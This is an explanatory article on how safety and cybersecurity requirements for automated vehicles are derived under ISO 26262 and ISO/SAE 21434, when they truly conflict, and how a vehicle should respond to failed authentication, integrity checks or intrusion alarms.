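# Conflicts between safety and security requirements in automated vehicles

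## How are safety and security requirements for an automated vehicle written?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose own computers steer, brake and accelerate it for all or part of a journey. Safety means freedom from unreasonable risk of harm to people, here mainly from faults and from the limits of the vehicle's functions. Security, short for cybersecurity, means protection of the vehicle and its data against deliberate attack. The two disciplines have separate standards and usually separate teams, but requirements from both apply to the same sensors, networks and brakes. A requirement from one discipline can make a requirement from the other harder or impossible to meet, which engineers call a conflict.

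Two international standards shape most of the work. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems malfunction. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers security and was developed jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the engineers' association SAE International. In both, a team analyses risk while the design is still a concept, derives goals from the analysis, refines the goals into requirements and then picks measures to meet them. ISO/SAE 21434 prescribes no particular technology. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), from the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, likewise describes ISO 26262 as a framework for what to do, with the "how" largely left to the company.

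Automatic braking is a useful example. A lidar sensor at the front of the vehicle measures distances with laser pulses and sends a list of the objects ahead over the vehicle network. An electronic control unit (ECU), one of the vehicle's many computers, uses the list to determine whether to brake. The network may be a controller area network (CAN), an older shared bus over which many ECUs exchange short messages, or Ethernet, which is faster and found in newer designs. The ratings given below for this example are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify each one.

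### From malfunction to safety goal

Safety engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They list the ways in which the function could malfunction (no braking, late braking, weak braking, braking for nothing) and set each one against the driving situations in which it could happen. Every combination gets three ratings:

- Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that are likely to kill.
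- Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and expresses how common the situation is. E4 covers situations that fill more than a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C1 to C3 and expresses whether the people involved can still avert the harm. At C1 at least 99% of drivers could do so, at C3 fewer than 90%.

A table in ISO 26262 converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously engineers must meet the requirements that follow. The table is equivalent to adding the three digits in the ratings. A total of ten gives ASIL D, the strictest level; nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. Below seven, ordinary quality management is enough.

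Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the lane on a city street and the automatic brakes do nothing. Severity is S3, and exposure is E4 because city traffic is common. If an attentive driver is at the wheel, the team could argue that most drivers would see the pedestrian and brake, which would make controllability C2 and the rating ASIL C. If nobody is driving, controllability is C3 and the same malfunction is rated ASIL D. The safety goal might then be that the vehicle brakes in time for an obstacle in its path.

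Braking without cause on a motorway is a separate hazard. Its controllability depends on the driver behind, and a team might rate it S2, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL C. The corresponding safety goal is that the vehicle does not brake hard without cause. The safety team therefore has two conflicting goals even before it considers attackers.

*In Search of Synergies in a Multi-Concern Development Lifecycle* (Skoglund, Warg and Sangchoolie, 2018) gives an example of such a goal. It analyses a hypothetical highway autopilot that might switch itself on along an ordinary country road. The paper rates this S3, E4 and C3, with C3 chosen because no human is in control. The resulting ASIL D safety goal is that the autopilot may only start on certified roads. The goal includes a safe state, in which the autopilot is off and a human is in control, and a time limit of 150 milliseconds, which is how long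 a fault can persist before it becomes dangerous. At 50 km/h a vehicle covers about two metres in that time.

ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. A lidar that is working correctly can still miss a pedestrian in dark clothes, and ISO 21448 covers that kind of shortfall. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, makes the same distinction. It uses "functional safety" only for malfunctions and "operational safety" for functional shortcomings, bad weather and foreseeable misuse.

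### From attack to security goal

A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) starts from assets, which ISO/SAE define as objects that have value or contribute to it. In the example, the main asset is the lidar's object list. Its availability matters, and so does its integrity, since a false list leads to false braking decisions. The team next writes a damage scenario, which describes the harm to a road user. In this case, the vehicle hits the pedestrian. The team then writes a threat scenario, which describes how an attacker could cause that harm. Here, an attacker who has taken over another ECU on the network replaces the lidar's messages with ones that leave out the pedestrian.

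Analysts then rate the attack's impact, which is how badly it would affect safety, finances, operation and privacy, and its feasibility, which is how easily someone could carry it out. A common way to rate feasibility is to score the effort required in five categories and add up the points, so that a high total means a difficult attack. For a radio attack on their autopilot, Skoglund and colleagues gave 7 points for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge of the system, 4 for the window of opportunity and 4 for equipment. The total of 24 put the attack in the class "unlikely". They scored its impact as 4 for safety, 2 for operation and 0 for privacy and finances, and used the highest score as the overall impact rating. They used the first draft of ISO/SAE 21434, but the published standard also bases risk on impact and feasibility.

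Each company chooses a table or formula that combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. For the forged object list, a team might rate the impact as severe and the feasibility as medium, giving a risk value of 4. The company then decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (through insurance, for instance) or retain it. If it chooses to reduce the risk, the team writes a security goal, such as "the object list reaches the braking function unaltered."

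The two analyses are similar in form, but they treat probability differently. Exposure in a HARA measures how often a situation comes up in ordinary driving. An attacker can wait for the worst situation or create it, so a TARA instead measures the effort an attack requires. That effort changes over the years. Once somebody publishes an attack tool, amateurs can carry out an attack that used to require an expert, so ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to keep monitoring for new weaknesses after the vehicle is on the road.

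### From goals to measures

Requirements, in the description that Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues (2024), in *TOMSAC*, give of the process, are strategies for reaching a goal that do not yet depend on a design. Measures are the concrete means, and the teams allocate each one either to a system in the vehicle or to its environment. For the braking example the two chains might look like this:

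| Step | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The brakes do not respond to a pedestrian | An attacker removes the pedestrian from the object list |
| Ratings | S3, E4, C3 | Severe impact, medium feasibility |
| Result | ASIL D | Risk value 4 |
| Goal | The vehicle brakes in time for an obstacle in its path | The object list reaches the braking function unaltered |
| Requirement | The ECU detects a corrupted, late or missing list within 100 milliseconds | The ECU acts only on lists that are recent and come from the lidar |
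| Measures | Checksum, message counter, timeout, second sensor | Message authentication code, freshness value |

A message authentication code is a short tag computed with a secret key, which lets the receiver check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. A freshness value is a counter or timestamp that lets the receiver reject old messages that an attacker replays. The checksum in the safety column catches accidental corruption, but an attacker who forges a message can compute a matching checksum. The authentication code detects such forgeries, but it also gives the ECU a new reason to discard a message that the safety goal depends on.

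In the autopilot study, the security goal repeats the safety goal word for word, because an attacker who defeats the security goal also defeats the safety goal. Skoglund and colleagues found that working on both together helped a team miss less, though it did not reduce the work at the analysis stage. Encryption was the only measure they found that served both disciplines. They left out one step of a full joint analysis, the trade-off between the two sets of results. Requirements can conflict, depend on each other, reinforce each other or be unrelated.

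### When no driver can take over

Fallback is what an automated vehicle does when it can no longer drive normally. In a car with driver assistance, the function switches itself off, a warning sounds and the driver takes over. This design is fail-safe, meaning that on failure the system goes to the state least likely to harm people, which for an assistance function is usually "off". The safe state in the autopilot study is of this kind, so it works only if somebody is there to drive.

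A driverless vehicle at motorway speed cannot respond to a failure by switching off its braking or steering. It has to be fail-operational, which means that it keeps working, perhaps with reduced performance, long enough to reach a minimal risk condition. The European Commission defines this condition as a "stable and stopped state" that lowers the risk of a crash. The vehicle reaches it by performing a minimal risk manoeuvre.

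Where and how the vehicle should stop depends on the circumstances. *Minimal risk condition*, a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A vehicle on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull over to the hard shoulder, brake gently and turn on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt on the spot. Draft guidance for the new UN regulation on automated driving, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls for a full stop with the parking brake on, and lists the lane, the shoulder, a highway exit and the nearest parking spot as possible places to stop. Some automated systems still rely on a person to take over when asked. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the same guidance, would set the same aim for systems with and without such a person, which is to stop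 in a safe location.

Without a driver to take over, the safety requirements change along with the controllability rating. The safety team could once write "switch off and warn", but it now needs the lidar, the network and the brakes to stay available through the failure. Security requirements apply to those same parts, and often require an ECU to reject, block or isolate something.

### What the standards require of each other

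ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 both require a company to identify the disciplines that interact with its own work and to set up communication channels with them. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 names cybersecurity among these disciplines and ISO/SAE 21434 names functional safety. ISO 26262 has included this requirement since its second edition in 2018. Automotive IQ's *Keeping up with design*, a trade article on that edition, presents the requirement as aimed mainly at cybersecurity. ISO/SAE 21434 also lists the concept-phase part of ISO 26262 among its normative references, the documents whose content counts as part of its own requirements. A TARA takes its safety impact ratings from that part.

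The two standards require little more than communication between the safety and security teams. ISO 26262 has an annex on how functional safety may interact with cybersecurity, but the annex is informative, which under ISO's rules means it sets no requirements. Neither standard ranks safety above security, or the reverse, or gives a procedure for resolving conflicts between their requirements. A company can meet the communication requirement in both standards by holding regular meetings and still have no agreed way to resolve a conflict. Researchers have proposed more extensive coordination, such as planned synchronisation points at which the teams compare their goals in a matrix, but these proposals are not part of either standard.

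Legislation can leave the same gap. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. If the system relies on information from outside the vehicle, the manufacturer must ensure the "availability, compatibility and security" of that information. The regulation does not specify which of these requirements takes priority when the only available information fails its security check.

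### Legal force, and what is about to change

Standards are voluntary, but UN regulations are binding in the countries that have adopted them under a 1958 agreement. In those countries, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a vehicle model, which means an authority must certify that the model meets the rules. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for cars, buses and trucks, and Regulation 156 does the same for software updates. The European Union has written Regulation 155 into its General Safety Regulation. According to Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, the standards bodies published ISO/SAE 21434 to help manufacturers implement Regulation 155.

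Regulation 157 is narrower and covers automated lane keeping, in which the vehicle drives itself in its lane and a human must take over on request. To get such a system approved, a manufacturer must also comply with Regulation 155 and consider cyber-attacks that affect the vehicle's safety. This links safety and security directly, but the regulation also leaves the manufacturer to decide how to balance them.

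A broader regulation on automated driving systems, number 185, is not yet law. The UN's vehicle forum approved it in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The text remains a draft for six months from 30 July, the date of the depositary notification (United Nations, 2026), and then enters into force unless more than a fifth of the member countries object, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (the structured argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring on the road than on tests with a pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. A UN working group has until November 2029 to review, among other things, how the cybersecurity and update rules apply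 to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The European Union has approved driverless vehicles in small series since 2022, with at most 1,500 registrations per type a year, and is lifting that cap for valet parking first.

Drafts of a third edition of ISO 26262 went out for public comment on 14 October 2026, according to BSI's *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, and HORIBA MIRA expected publication around the end of 2027. The revision includes Part 2, which contains the cybersecurity annex, as shown in *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The 2018 edition remains current until the new one is published.

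On the security side, ISO/SAE TR 8477, a technical report on verification and validation, was published on 25 November 2026. Its companion, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, covers assurance levels and attack feasibility. It was still awaiting approval then, although *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) had expected it in early 2026. A second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is further off. According to *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (Krzeszewski, 2025), drafting was to start in 2026 and take at least three years, with no change to the standard's scope or structure. The planned changes include more guidance on TARA and on components that suppliers develop before they know the vehicle, but no procedure for conflicts with safety.

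## When do two requirements really conflict?

A safety requirement and a security requirement for the same vehicle can relate in four ways, only one of which is conflict. Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès described the four in 2010. *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Piètre-Cambacédès and colleagues, 2015) presented them to engineers of industrial plants, and Sabaliauskaite and colleagues later applied them to vehicles.

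- Conditional dependency means that one requirement can hold only if the other does. A safety team may require the airbags to inflate in a crash. The German research institute fortiss notes that a remote attacker could disable them, so the requirement holds only if attackers cannot reach the airbag controller.
- Mutual reinforcement means that meeting one requirement helps to meet the other. A message authentication code that stops forged lidar messages also reveals messages that electrical noise has corrupted. A second sensor, added in case the lidar fails, gives the ECU something to compare a forged object list with.
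- Antagonism is the technical name for conflict. After a crash the doors should unlock so that rescuers can reach the occupants, but to keep thieves out they should stay locked.
- Independence means that neither requirement affects the other. Encrypting the phone contacts in the entertainment system makes no difference to the warning for worn brake pads.

One measure can appear in several of these categories. The authentication code helps the safety team detect corruption, but checking it also delays the braking decision. Whether authentication conflicts with safety therefore depends on the specific pair of requirements and the design.

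### Direction, intensity and the events behind a requirement

Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) thought the four definitions needed tightening, so in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* they rewrote them in terms of the undesirable event each requirement exists to prevent. Their running example is a door in a building that may catch fire or attract a burglar.

- Events A and B are antagonistic with respect to C if one of them always results, whether or not C happens. If the door is unlocked, the burglar walks in. If it is locked, people are trapped in the fire.
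- B is conditionally dependent on A if B happens whenever A does.
- A reinforces B if every combination of events that leads to the accident and includes B also includes A. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if an attacker forges the lidar's list and the radar fails too. Preventing either event is enough, so the reinforcement is mutual.
- A and B are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) and neither reinforces the other.

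Kolb and colleagues also wanted future definitions to record the direction, intensity and nature of each interaction. The airbag dependency runs from security to safety, because an intruder can stop the airbags but a faulty airbag does not let an intruder in. Intensity is how strongly one requirement affects the other. Nature covers whether the effect helps or harms, and whether it is a mild influence or a strict dependency. If the dependency is strict, someone also has to decide which team is responsible for the part both rely on.

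Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, had already proposed a way to measure intensity in industrial control systems. They describe the state of a system as a set of facts, such as "the valve is open", and compare it with lists of safe, unsafe, secure and insecure conditions. The safety degree of a state is the number of safe conditions it meets minus the number of unsafe ones, and they calculate the security degree the same way. A state is conflicting if it is safe but insecure, or secure but unsafe. A change to the system has conflicting effects if it raises one degree and lowers the other. In their pipeline example, a security patch accidentally blocks a backup protective action.

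A change can have conflicting effects and still leave the system both safe and secure, because the system may then meet fewer of the safe conditions without meeting any unsafe one. Engineers might accept such a change, but a conflicting state needs fixing. Whether the count of conditions met rises or falls is more reliable than how much it changes, because a simple count treats a failed brake and a failed warning lamp as equally serious.

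Sabaliauskaite and colleagues include direction and intensity in their classification and add two relations between failures and attacks, "enabling" and "blocking". If the ECU that checks software signatures crashes, the failure may enable an attack. If the vehicle's modem breaks down, the failure blocks any attack that would have come through it. These relations help analysts trace how an accident could unfold, but they are not conflicts between requirements, because failures and attacks are not requirements.

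### A test for conflicts

Engineers use the word "conflict" for three situations that need different responses. Sometimes the requirements are logically incompatible, so no design can meet both. Sometimes a suitable design exists but needs more time, bandwidth, memory or money than the project has. Sometimes the requirements are compatible, but two teams disagree because their methods or professional cultures differ. To tell these situations apart, it helps to ask which assumption about the vehicle or its surroundings would have to change to remove the conflict.

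The burning building is an example of logical incompatibility. Kolb and colleagues modelled it in Alloy and Event-B, two formal languages that let a computer check a design against its requirements. In the Alloy model, security means that nobody can open any door at any time, so every fire breaks one of the requirements. The requirements are compatible only under the assumption that the building never burns. In the Event-B model, the door must be shut only while a burglar is present and open only while there is a fire. This requires the weaker assumption that a fire and a burglary never coincide. Kolb and colleagues call both assumptions unrealistic, but the Event-B requirements conflict in far fewer situations.

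Requirements engineers call such goals divergent, a term from computer scientist Axel van Lamsweerde's work. Two goals G1 and G2 diverge if they contradict each other in some situation B, called the boundary condition, that can occur. If D is the known facts about the system's surroundings, then D ∧ B ∧ G1 ∧ G2 is impossible, while D ∧ B ∧ G1 and D ∧ B ∧ G2 are each possible. For the Event-B door, B is a burglary during a fire. For practical purposes, two requirements are logically incompatible if they can be reconciled only by assuming that B never happens, and no engineer can ensure that it never does.

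In both models, a door is passable either for everyone or for no one. In many cars, however, the inside handle opens a door that is locked from the outside, so occupants can get out, a thief cannot get in, and the conflict disappears. It returns when the occupants are unconscious and rescuers must open the door from outside, because a door unlocked for rescuers is also unlocked for thieves. If the doors unlock only when the crash sensors trigger, the boundary condition shrinks to an attempted theft at the scene of a crash, which is a small risk to accept so that rescuers can reach people trapped inside.

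When two requirements compete for a resource, resolving the conflict means changing the assumption about how much of that resource is available. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues studied platoons, in which vehicles follow a leader closely and receive its speed instructions by radio. Encrypting the messages adds delay, and a late instruction to slow down can cause a collision. They propose hardware with enough processing power, memory and bus capacity, and lighter encryption if full encryption uses too much of these resources. More capacity would remove this conflict, at least while the vehicle is still being designed. A vehicle already on the road keeps its old processor, so its owner has to treat the limit as fixed.

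Their example of software updates is different, because security competes with a commercial requirement rather than with safety. An update can take a vehicle out of service, and the harm they describe is lost productivity. They suggest adding a second memory bank, so that the vehicle can run from one bank while the new software installs in the other. Since extra memory solves the problem, the conflict again seems to come from a limited resource.

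A difference of method or culture can be resolved without changing the vehicle or its surroundings. Zhao (2026) gives an example in *此安全非彼安全*. Chinese engineers commonly use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Suppose a manufacturer argues that its automated vehicle has a countermeasure for every hazard it has identified. An attacker could invalidate this argument by bypassing the signature check on updates and installing software that changes the perception system's thresholds. If the review documents simply call this an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the HARA was complete and never request a threat model or evidence that the signature check works. Zhao proposes using a separate Chinese word for security. That could improve the review considerably, but it would not resolve any conflict between requirements, because the safety argument and the signature check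 were already compatible.

### Redundancy and the attacker

Menon and Vidalis (2021), in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, list areas where safety and security tend to conflict in safety-critical systems of any kind. Their table has twenty rows, arranged by phase from requirements and design to operation, plus a group on risk assessment. Each row marks an area where the usual goals and techniques are liable to conflict, but they warn that a given system may have no conflict there. They left a case study for future work, so the table is better used as a checklist than as a record of what goes wrong in real projects.

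Safety engineers use redundancy, meaning several different components for the same task, so that no single failure is fatal. In discussing the requirements phase, Menon and Vidalis object that an attacker chooses targets deliberately, which can undermine this protection. In discussing the design phase, they add that more components make supply chains more complicated and create more places where a vulnerability can enter.

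The effect of a deliberate attack depends on how the vehicle combines its sensors. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating any one sensor and that attempts on different sensors succeed or fail independently. The 10% is invented, but it allows a comparison:

| Braking rule | Chance of hiding a real obstacle | Chance of faking an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 10% |
| Two sensors, either can trigger braking | 1% | 19% |
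| Two sensors, both must agree | 19% | 1% |
| Three sensors, majority decides | 2.8% | 2.8% |

With two sensors, redundancy makes one attack harder and the other easier. Adding a third makes both attacks harder than they are with a single sensor, so the conflict comes from the budget for sensors. The assumption of independence matters more than the 10%. If one compromised ECU lets the attacker alter all the sensors' messages at once, every figure in the table goes back to 10%. The objection at the requirements phase is essentially that the benefit of redundancy shrinks in this way. That doesn't make the requirements conflict, because no security requirement forbids the extra sensors.

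The larger attack surface looks more like a real conflict, but it is another competition for resources. A flaw in a third sensor from a third supplier might let an attacker onto the vehicle network and from there to the steering. A gateway between the sensor and the rest of the network could prevent this by letting through only the sensor's object list, but gateways and supplier checks cost money and take engineering time.

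### Random delays and fixed deadlines

Some encryption routines take slightly longer for some keys than for others, and an attacker who times them often enough can work out the key. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is vulnerable to this. One defence is to add a random delay. Safety engineers rely on a program's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take to run, so Menon and Vidalis list unpredictable delays as a potential safety concern.

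A deadline limits how long a run can take but does not require every run to take equally long. In the braking example, the ECU has 100 milliseconds to detect a bad object list. If a routine takes at most 3 milliseconds and the random delay never exceeds 2, the worst case is 5 milliseconds, and the safety team can check that figure like any other. If the deadline left only 1 millisecond to spare, the two requirements would compete for time. They would be logically incompatible only if the delay had no upper limit, and the defence does not need an unlimited delay.

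Programmers can also write the routine so that its running time does not depend on the key. This gives the attacker nothing useful to measure and makes the timing easier for the safety team to predict. It is usually a stronger defence than random delays, which an attacker can average out over many measurements. The safety deadline in this row therefore conflicts with one particular security measure, random delays, but is compatible with the underlying security requirement that timing must not reveal the key.

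### Other rows in the taxonomy

The same test separates several other rows:

| Area | Usual safety practice | Usual security practice | The clash vanishes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating risk | Treat likelihood and consequence as independent | Expect bigger consequences to attract attackers | The teams accept two methods |
| Monitoring with AI | Avoid AI in the most critical systems | Use AI to detect attacks | The monitor runs outside the critical system |
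| Patching | Revalidate changed software | Install patches as threats emerge | Validation finishes before attackers act |
| Sharing information | Publicise accidents and near misses | Restrict details that could help attackers | Every affected vehicle has the fix |
| Incident in progress | Stop the harm at once | Sometimes let an attack run, to gather intelligence | The attack endangers nobody |
| Compromised unit | Bring the wider system to a safe state | Isolate the unit | Another unit can take over its task |

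Safety and security analysts estimate risk differently, but this is not a real conflict because a vehicle can meet the requirements from both analyses. The same applies to the rows that contrast numerical safety estimates with security judgements, and to the row on the UK's legal test that safety risks be "as low as reasonably practicable", which has no explicit counterpart in security. Another row contrasts safety integrity levels with the lack of such levels in security, a difference that may shrink in the car industry because the planned ISO/SAE PAS 8475 covers assurance levels. These differences can still cause trouble if the teams use them to argue over a shared budget. Monitoring with AI is also a weak example of a conflict, because the manufacturer can analyse the vehicle's data on its own servers.

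Safety and security requirements can conflict over when to release a software patch. Until the patch has been validated, the manufacturer must choose between keeping software with a known security weakness and installing software whose effect on safety nobody has confirmed.

The rows on information and on incidents in progress contain temporary logical incompatibilities. A manufacturer cannot both publish and withhold the same technical detail, and this conflict lasts until every affected vehicle has been repaired. The manufacturer can often narrow it by publishing the circumstances of an accident while withholding the method of attack. During an incident, it may be defensible to watch an attacker copy the navigation history, but if the attacker has reached the brakes of a moving car, the safety team's requirement to stop the harm rules out observation.

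Isolating a suspect ECU creates a real conflict between security and safety when no other unit can do its job. If a single ECU controls the brakes, disconnecting it cuts off the attacker's access but also leaves the vehicle unable to stop. A second brake controller would remove the conflict, as long as the same attack could not compromise both.

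## Should a vehicle that suspects an attack stop, lock itself or keep driving?

A door that must open in a fire but keep out burglars also needs a default for when its electric lock loses power. A fail-safe lock releases the door, and a fail-secure lock keeps it shut. More generally, a fail-secure system denies access or action when something fails or is in doubt, so that an attacker gains nothing. Either default can last for days because a door needs no power or supervision to stay open or shut.

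A driverless car at motorway speed has no safe resting position. In Fierce Electronics' *Safety, security*, a 2020 interview, the functional safety manager Bill Taylor imagines an anomaly in a vehicle's diagnostics that might be an attack. Locking the system down is reasonable from a security perspective, but Taylor warns that it could be extremely dangerous at 70 miles per hour (31 metres per second).

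| Principle | Door when the power fails | Driverless car at speed when a steering unit is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The lock releases | The unit switches off and nobody steers |
| Fail-secure | The lock stays shut | The car rejects the unit's commands and nobody steers |
| Fail-operational | A battery keeps the lock and card reader working | A backup steers, perhaps more slowly, until the car has stopped |

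Only the last row keeps the car under control, and it requires a backup. How much the backup must be able to do depends on the fault. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), a vehicle may need to continue its journey in a reduced form after some faults, but only has to reach a minimal risk condition after others. That condition is not necessarily safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adopts a distinction drawn by Stolte and colleagues, who reserve "safe state" for conditions whose risk is acceptable. A car that has stopped in a live traffic lane may have reached its minimal risk condition and still pose an unacceptable risk.

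### A brake command that fails authentication

A brake ECU may receive a command to brake hard that appears to come from the driving computer but has an incorrect message authentication code. An attacker may have forged the message, but electrical noise may also have flipped a bit, or the freshness counters of the two units may have drifted apart after one of them restarted. The safety team wants a genuine brake command to take effect even if its code is wrong, while the security team wants the ECU to discard the message, because the code gives no protection against forgery if the ECU ignores a mismatch.

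If the suspicion is false, the effect of discarding the message depends on how long the fault lasts. At 50 km/h, with the computer repeating the command every 20 milliseconds, one lost message means the car travels another 28 centimetres before it brakes. But if the counters have drifted apart, every repeat fails too and the car never brakes. The ECU therefore needs a limit, such as five failures in a row, after which it treats the connection as lost and starts its fallback. By then the car has travelled 1.4 metres, plus the distance it covers in the time authentication normally takes.

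A compromise is to act on the doubtful message but limit its effect. The brake ECU might brake at no more than 2 m/s², about a quarter of what the car can do on a dry road. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* recommends that when a team resolves a conflict in favour of one discipline, it adds another layer of protection for the other. Here, accepting the message favours safety, so the team adds the braking cap for security.

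Capping how hard the car brakes on a suspect command is dangerous when the command is genuine. From 50 km/h, full braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in 12 metres, while capped braking takes 48. With the cap, the car would hit a pedestrian standing 20 metres ahead at 38 km/h, whereas full braking would stop it in time. To reduce this risk, the brake ECU needs a second source of information. For example, it can lift the cap if a radar wired directly to it also detects an obstacle.

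An attacker who can forge messages can still make the car brake lightly at any moment. Without a time limit on doubtful commands, the attacker could stop the car in seven seconds. An attacker who can also deceive the radar can trigger full braking. But the ECU can usually refuse a doubtful command to release the brakes or accelerate, because if the suspicion is false, the worst result is that the car goes slower than it should.

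### A steering ECU that fails its integrity check

When a vehicle starts, an electronic control unit (ECU) can check whether its software is still what the manufacturer installed. The usual method, secure boot, verifies a cryptographic signature over the whole program before running it. If this check fails in the steering ECU of a parked car, the security team wants the ECU to refuse to run, because altered software could steer the car into oncoming traffic. The safety team also wants this, because the car cannot crash if it does not set off.

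Refusing to drive is a good default for a parked car whose software fails its check, even though the alarm may be false. The software may be intact while the key for checking it is wrong, for instance after a botched repair. Losing the use of the car is a nuisance on most days, but a danger if the owner is fleeing a wildfire. A stored backup copy of the software makes a failed check less disruptive, but the backup can contain a weakness that the manufacturer has since patched. Refusing to drive also gives an attacker an easy way to immobilise a car, because changing a single byte is enough to fail the check.

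A brief drop in voltage may also restart a steering ECU while the car is on the motorway, and if the ECU then blocks its own startup, the car has no steering. In a moving car, either a second steering controller has to take over, or the ECU has to start from the backup copy and the car has to head for a place to stop. To apply the right rule, the ECU has to detect whether the car is moving. If it gets the speed from a network message, an attacker can forge that message so that the ECU in a parked car applies the more lenient rule for a moving one. A wheel sensor wired directly to the ECU makes this harder.

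Dafoe, Chen and Chen (2026), in *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs*, say that an ECU usually has to start within 50 to 100 milliseconds, and they consider it impractical to check a signature over the whole program in that time. They describe earlier proposals to check the software at shutdown, before the next start, or to let the ECU start and finish the check in the background. Checking at shutdown may miss a change made while the car is parked, and checking in the background lets unchecked software run until the check finishes.

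DACER repeatedly checks randomly chosen blocks of the software. If an attacker has altered a fraction *p* of the blocks and the ECU checks *c* blocks at random, the chance of detecting the change is roughly 1 − (1 − *p*)^*c*. With 1% of the blocks altered and 50 blocks per check, one check detects the change 39% of the time and ten checks detect it 99% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a small alteration can go undetected for some time.

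When a check fails, DACER's storage chip immediately restores the last good version without interrupting the ECU. But the malicious code is still running in working memory, and only a reboot removes it. Rebooting is also a common response to attacks on ordinary computers, but *Red-Zone*, a 2019 paper on intrusion response in vehicles, warns that stopping a safety-critical component can cause an accident. In DACER, the other ECUs therefore report the failure to the vehicle's main controller, which has information about the traffic situation and decides when to reboot.

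Dafoe and colleagues built a prototype from six Raspberry Pi computers. Each step of a spot check took less than 40 milliseconds, and restoring the storage took 1.3 seconds. They say that how the main controller should choose when to restore an ECU is still an open challenge. A driverless car could first drive to a safe place, but if the suspect unit is the steering ECU, the attacker's software steers it there. A second steering controller avoids that. In DACER, a compromised ECU that has not yet failed its own check can also falsely report a healthy one and so prompt a reboot that the car did not need.

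### An intrusion alarm on the motorway

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 110 km/h when its intrusion detection system, which watches the network for signs of attack, raises an alarm. The security team wants to contain the attack by isolating the suspect electronic control unit (ECU), or by switching it off and restoring a backup. The safety team wants the system to lose its abilities gradually, which *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* calls graceful degradation, but an immediate shutdown could remove them all at once.

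If the alarm is false, the car has disabled a working unit or stopped on a motorway unnecessarily. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones, because attacks are rare. For example, if one journey in 100,000 involved an attack, even a detector that caught every attack and raised a false alarm on only one journey in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms for each real one.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence before the car reacts, although waiting gives a real attacker more time. *From ECU to VSOC* (2025), which deals with attacks through diagnostic services, notes that ordinary operation produces many of the same log entries as an attack. It proposes checking them against the state of the vehicle and its service records, either in the car or at the manufacturer's security operations centre. *Advanced IDPS Architecture for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*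 (Kalli Valappil, Vogel and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector in an isolated area of each ECU's processor that combines several events before it confirms an intrusion. The detector then warns the other ECUs, which either keep using the suspect unit's data or switch to a degraded mode. The design assumes that an attacker who takes over the rest of the ECU cannot break into the isolated area.

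#### Choosing a response

An operations centre can take hours or longer to analyse an attack. Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, therefore designed a system that selects a response inside the vehicle. Their list has 33 entries, from "no action" and extra logging to isolation, a restart and a safe mode. REACT rates the impact of the attack as

*I* = *w*ₛ*S* + *w*ꜰ*F* + *w*ₒ*O* + *w*ₚ*P* + *w*ₑ*E*

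where *S*, *F*, *O* and *P* stand for the effects on safety, finances, operation and privacy, *E* for the driving environment, and each *w* is a weight. Every effect is worth 0, 1, 10 or 100 points. In the prototype *E* depends only on speed: 0 below 30 km/h, 1 from 30, 10 from 50 and 100 from 75. The cost of a response is a similar weighted sum of what it does to availability and performance. One selection method picks the response with the greatest benefit among those that cost less than the impact of the attack.

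This rule can forbid a response in a parked car and permit the same response on the motorway. For example, an attack that scores 10 for safety and 10 for operation, with all the weights set to 1, has an impact of 20 when the car is parked and 120 at 110 km/h. A response that scores 100 for lost availability and 10 for lost performance has a cost of 110, so the rule permits it only in the second case. Attacks become more dangerous at speed, but so does switching off the component under attack, and the cost formula leaves that out. Designers could make the cost depend on speed as well. REACT also lets them attach preconditions, so they could allow a restart only when the vehicle is stationary.

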